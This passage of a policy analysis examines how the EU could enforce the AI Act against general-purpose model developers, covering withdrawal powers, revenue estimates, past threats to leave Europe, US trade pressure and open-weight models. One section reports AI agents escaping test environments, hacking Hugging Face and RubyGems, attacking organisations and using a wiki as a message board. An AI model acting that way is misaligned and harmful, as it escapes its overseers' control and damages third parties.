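The wording does not strictly require a dialogue or an evaluation before a withdrawal. The Commission needs an evaluation only for the second kind of request. But EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so outside an emergency it would struggle to defend a withdrawal in court if it had not tried something milder first.

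Article 93 applies only to developers and does not mention internet providers, app stores or cloud hosts. If a developer ignored a request, the Commission would have to rely mainly on fines. For a chatbot built by the model's own developer, the AI Office also has the general powers of an EU product-safety authority. As a last resort against a serious risk, these powers let it have other companies restrict access to a website.

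### The first four months

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission's AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks about how a developer assesses and reduces risks, its "first tool of choice". The office says it may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 developers received one, mostly companies that were not already talking to the office.

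In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

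OpenAI filed a report on the wiki but did not formally report an attack by its agents on RubyGems, a library of shared code, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report.

In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, summarising Euronews). It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc,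 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing. A Commission official replied that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the official is right, the Commission cannot withdraw an escaped model that was never on sale in the EU. It would have to act against a different model that had not escaped.

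The AI Office has practical reasons to prefer talks with developers over formal decisions. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the developers know far more about their models than it does. Court challenges to a formal decision could also take years. But talks depend on companies being candid, and they can be slow. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market, and to develop ways to check what developers report about themselves.

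### What a developer stands to lose

American accounting rules require companies to report domestic and foreign revenue separately, but not EU revenue, so the EU's share has to be estimated. OpenAI disclosed under another EU law that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. ChatGPT as a whole had about 800 million weekly users worldwide at the time. These figures suggest an EU share of around 15%, although one is monthly and the other weekly, and Europeans may pay more or less than the average user.

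Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Sacra, citing the company's share prospectus. Sacra also estimates that by the end of October, revenue had reached a rate of $80 billion a year. A fourth quarter at that rate would bring the total for 2026 to about $53 billion. The table assumes that running the models costs half of revenue and that EU compliance occupies 200 people at $1 million each.

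| Rough estimates for Anthropic, in billions of dollars a year | EU share 10% | EU share 15% | EU share 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU revenue | 5.3 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Profit lost if all its models left the EU | 2.7 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Maximum fine | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Compliance staff | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Paperwork and testing are cheap by comparison. At a 15% share, and ignoring precedent, Anthropic should pay for the compliance staff if it thinks the chance of losing the EU for a year is above 5%. Precedent probably matters less here than in the earlier hypothetical example, because most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on these duties, and California and New York have passed overlapping laws. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Gmeiner, 2026) adds that companies often apply EU rules worldwide because maintaining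 one version of a product costs less than maintaining two.

A demand that slowed a developer down would be much harder to enforce. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If a safety rule had delayed that growth by three months worldwide, it would have cost the company about $2.7 billion in profit on the same assumptions. To avoid losing $4.0 billion in Europe, Anthropic would accept the delay only if it thought the chance of a withdrawal was above about two in three. (If it expected to be shut out for longer than a year, a smaller chance would be enough.)

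The maximum fine also looks too small to enforce a withdrawal. Anthropic would give up $4.0 billion a year if it obeyed and risk a $1.6 billion fine if it refused. The Commission could probably fine it again if it kept refusing, and banks and hospitals would hesitate to use a model that the Commission had told Anthropic to withdraw. Anthropic, which has been a listed company since November, would also have to explain its refusal to shareholders. These pressures may well be enough to make it comply, but they come mostly from customers and investors.

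### Which companies carried out their own threats

Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened an office in Dublin that year and later signed the code of practice. Altman had objected to a draft that might have put models like GPT-4 in the Act's high-risk category, and the final law did not automatically put them there. But OpenAI was also lobbying on this point through the usual channels, so his remark may have had little effect on the law.

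Google's delay in launching its chatbot Bard in the EU was different because Google had not asked for any change in the law. It left the EU out when it opened Bard to 180 countries in May 2023. It planned a European launch for June but postponed it after Ireland's privacy regulator complained that it had not seen Google's assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard there on 13 July with clearer notices and more controls for users.

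Meta went further, saying in July 2024 that it would withhold its image-processing models from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment there. The licences for its open-weight releases Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the image-processing models. Meta's main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators, who had made it pause training on Europeans' posts.

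Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence and two other features in the EU. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest technology companies open their products to competitors. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones the following spring, but iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, was still missing at the end of 2025. By then Apple was calling for the law's repeal.

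| Company | What it threatened or withheld | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All its services | Dropped the threat within two days |
| Google, 2023 | Bard | Launched about two months late, with changes |
| Meta, 2024–25 | Image-reading Llama models | Kept the exclusion in two generations of licences |
| Apple, 2024–25 | Apple Intelligence, iPhone Mirroring | Released the first after a delay, withheld the second |

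Altman's remark was bargaining, and Google delayed mostly to comply. Meta and Apple were also bargaining, but they carried out their threats. They had little to lose because the products were new. Meta was giving its models away, and few people were likely to return an iPhone because it lacked a feature they had never used. When Meta told investors in 2022 that it might have to stop offering Facebook and Instagram in Europe, it had a great deal to lose, and it stayed. Google did close an established service, Google News, in Spain from 2014 to 2022 over a law requiring it to pay publishers, but the service carried no advertising.

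A developer earning billions of dollars from European subscriptions is therefore unlikely to leave over the AI Act. It is more likely to release its next model late in Europe, or without some features. This is an easy way to put pressure on the Commission because geoblocking a model takes much less work than building a second version of it.

### What Europe would lose

The cost to Europe of losing one leading model depends on how good the best alternative is. Suppose Anthropic's EU customers pay $8 billion a year for something worth $16 billion to them. If they can switch to a rival that is 90% as valuable at the same price, they lose $1.6 billion a year, plus the cost of switching. If the best remaining model is only half as valuable, they lose $8 billion. The 18 days without Claude Fable 5 suggest that the smaller loss is more realistic when only one model is withdrawn, at least for customers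 who can switch as easily as OpenRouter's.

Withdrawing a model can also harm European security. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, according to Cornelißen. European companies need such models to find weaknesses in their own software. If the Commission removed a model because it was too good at hacking, European defenders would lose it while attackers elsewhere kept it.

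The same problem affects most of the dangers that the Act calls systemic. An engineered virus or an escaped AI agent can reach Europe from a country where the model is still on sale. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face did not need permission to operate in the EU. The harm that a ban itself prevents, which is part of the condition for carrying it out, would therefore be small even if no European used a VPN. Withdrawing a model from Europe would protect Europeans from these dangers mainly if it made the developer change the model everywhere.

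The Commission therefore gains more from threatening a withdrawal than from ordering one. The developers can see this and may doubt that the Commission would act. The threat is more credible for harms that occur where people use the model, such as manipulation of its users, because a withdrawal would directly prevent much of that harm.

### American pressure

The United States has opposed the EU's digital rules with growing force since President Trump returned to office. In February 2025 he ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations that hurt American technology companies. In August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with such rules. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September over its advertising business, he threatened a trade investigation.

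In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative then named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in America, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Act and described threats to withhold AI from Europe as blackmail.

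The Commission condemned the visa bans and promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" to unjustified measures. It had earlier called regulating business on its own territory a sovereign right. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 EU law for such disputes, allows joint retaliation against a country that uses trade to force a change of policy, but the Commission is not known to have used it.

American pressure has not stopped the fines. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google another $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, and Trump again threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. The fine was about 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, while the law allows up to 10%. The Commission may have kept it low to avoid a trade war, though it has other reasons to set fines below the maximum. It also reportedly delayed the 2025 fine by a few days because its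 trade commissioner was worried about a tariff deal. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but European companies wanted that too, and the technical standards were late.

The threat of tariffs is now somewhat weaker. The Supreme Court ruling that undid most of Brazil's tariff also took away the president's quickest way to impose one. A tariff over digital rules would now probably need a formal investigation first, which takes months. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and according to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make it easier to agree on global AI rules.

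None of the American measures so far was a response to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The US government would find it awkward to object to those rules in principle, since it took an American model offline itself in June. The Federal Trade Commission also sent its own demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents on 14 October, the day Euronews reported the EU's information requests, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. An EU information request or modest fine over those incidents would probably bring little retaliation, but a withdrawal that cost an American company $8 billion in sales would be far more provocative.

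### Weights that Europeans have already downloaded

The AI Act exempts developers of most open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and appointing a representative in the EU, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of the most capable open-weight models therefore have the same safety duties as developers of hosted ones. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a developer also loses the exemption if its licence restricts who may use the model commercially, as Llama's does for the very largest companies.

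Under the guidelines, a developer is not responsible when someone else brings its model into the EU if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out any distribution or use of the model there. A company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the duties of the model's provider under the Act.

This rule lets the Commission act against a company with staff and assets in Europe. But that company may be unable to carry out the duties. A start-up in Lyon that builds a legal assistant on another company's model cannot easily assess whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and it does not know how the developer trained the model. Most such companies would choose another model. The rule would then work as a partial ban on the model's commercial use, even though the Commission had not ordered one.

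Meta's licence may not count as a clear exclusion, because it lets Europeans use other companies' products that contain the restricted models. If it is not a clear exclusion, Meta remains responsible for models it has told Europeans not to use. The question is not yet urgent because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 4 and the original version of DeepSeek's R1.

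It is unclear what recalling an open-weight model would mean in practice. The Act defines a recall for AI systems, the finished products built on models, as getting them back from the organisations that use them, taking them out of service or disabling them. Withdrawal means stopping further supply. A developer could withdraw an open-weight model by deleting the official files, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded, and the Commission could hardly justify fining it for that.

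Article 93 also does not let the Commission send a request to everyone who has a copy of the model. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own server for its own staff is normally a user of the model, not its provider. It might stop using a recalled model on its lawyers' advice, but Article 93 would not oblige it to. The Commission could do more by evaluating an open-weight model before release, if the developer valued the European market enough to wait for the result.

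### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed a way for states to use market exclusion together. An international organisation would set minimum standards for AI safety and check whether each country enforced them within its borders. It would certify the countries that did, and leave them to supervise companies. Member states would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country advanced chips.

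Trager and colleagues took the idea from existing institutions. The UN's civil aviation body audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and some governments restrict flights from countries that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author, now chairs the independent panel of scientists that advises the EU on enforcing the AI Act.

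The proposal would make it harder for a developer to escape the rules by moving to a lenient country, because that whole country would lose access to members' markets. It would also give every company there a reason to want better regulation. But it would punish careful developers along with careless ones and remove substitutes. If the EU refused to certify the United States, Europeans would lose Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini together, which is closer to the case in the example above where the best remaining model is only half as valuable. The import ban would also be hard to apply, because almost any product might soon include some AI in its supply chain, and customs officers cannot see which model wrote a car's software.

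### Whether a coalition would make the threat more credible

A coalition can threaten a company with a larger loss. In the invented example at the start, a company that stood to lose 360 complied only if it put the chance of a ban above 44%. If three such countries made the same demand and one set of changes, still costing 160, satisfied them all, the company would stand to lose 1,080 and would comply at any chance above 15%. The cost of the precedent might also fall, because the coalition would already include some of the governments the company feared.

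The members gain too if they share the cost of retaliation. The country acting alone lost 40 more from its ban than it gained, and retaliation accounted for 100 of its costs. If three countries split that 100 equally, each would gain about 27 overall, without counting reputation. VPNs would also become less useful, since users would have fewer neighbouring countries to connect through.

The coalition can lose these gains if all three members must agree to the ban. Suppose each member is only 50% likely to carry it out and decides independently. One country acting alone would succeed, because 50% is above the 44% it needs. But the chance that all three agree is 12.5%, which is below the 15% needed to persuade the company, so the coalition would fail. The foreign government could also direct all its retaliation at one member, leaving it 40 worse off while the others gained 60 each. The others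 would gain enough to compensate that member, but they would have to promise this beforehand.

Research on sanctions between states gives some support to both points. *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) found that sanctions by several countries succeeded more often than sanctions by one, contrary to earlier studies. Drezner (2000) found that coalitions tended to fall apart after imposing sanctions unless an international organisation held them together.

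The EU already has much of what such a coalition would need. Its 27 members share one law, and the Commission can act under Article 93 without asking each of them to impose its own ban. Meta or OpenAI could easily ignore a small country acting alone, as Meta ignored Nepal, but a small EU member's demands are backed by the whole EU market. The harm from retaliation is harder to share, because the United States can put tariffs on specific goods such as German cars or French wine, and the governments concerned would press the Commission to back down.

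Adding Britain, Canada, Japan or South Korea would increase what a developer could lose, especially if the countries agreed on common tests and accepted each other's findings. The EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and the campaigners' open letter asks it to back Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI. Such a group could start with duties that developers could easily meet, such as prompt reporting of incidents, and agree in advance on what would trigger a joint ban. It would be much less convincing if it demanded that the leading American developers slow down while their own government wanted them to speed up.

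The United States would be the most valuable member, because it can order American developers to change a model everywhere. With its support, the other members would seldom need to exclude an American model from their own markets. They would still need a joint threat of exclusion against developers in non-member countries, and they would have the same difficulties with those developers' open-weight models as the EU has alone.
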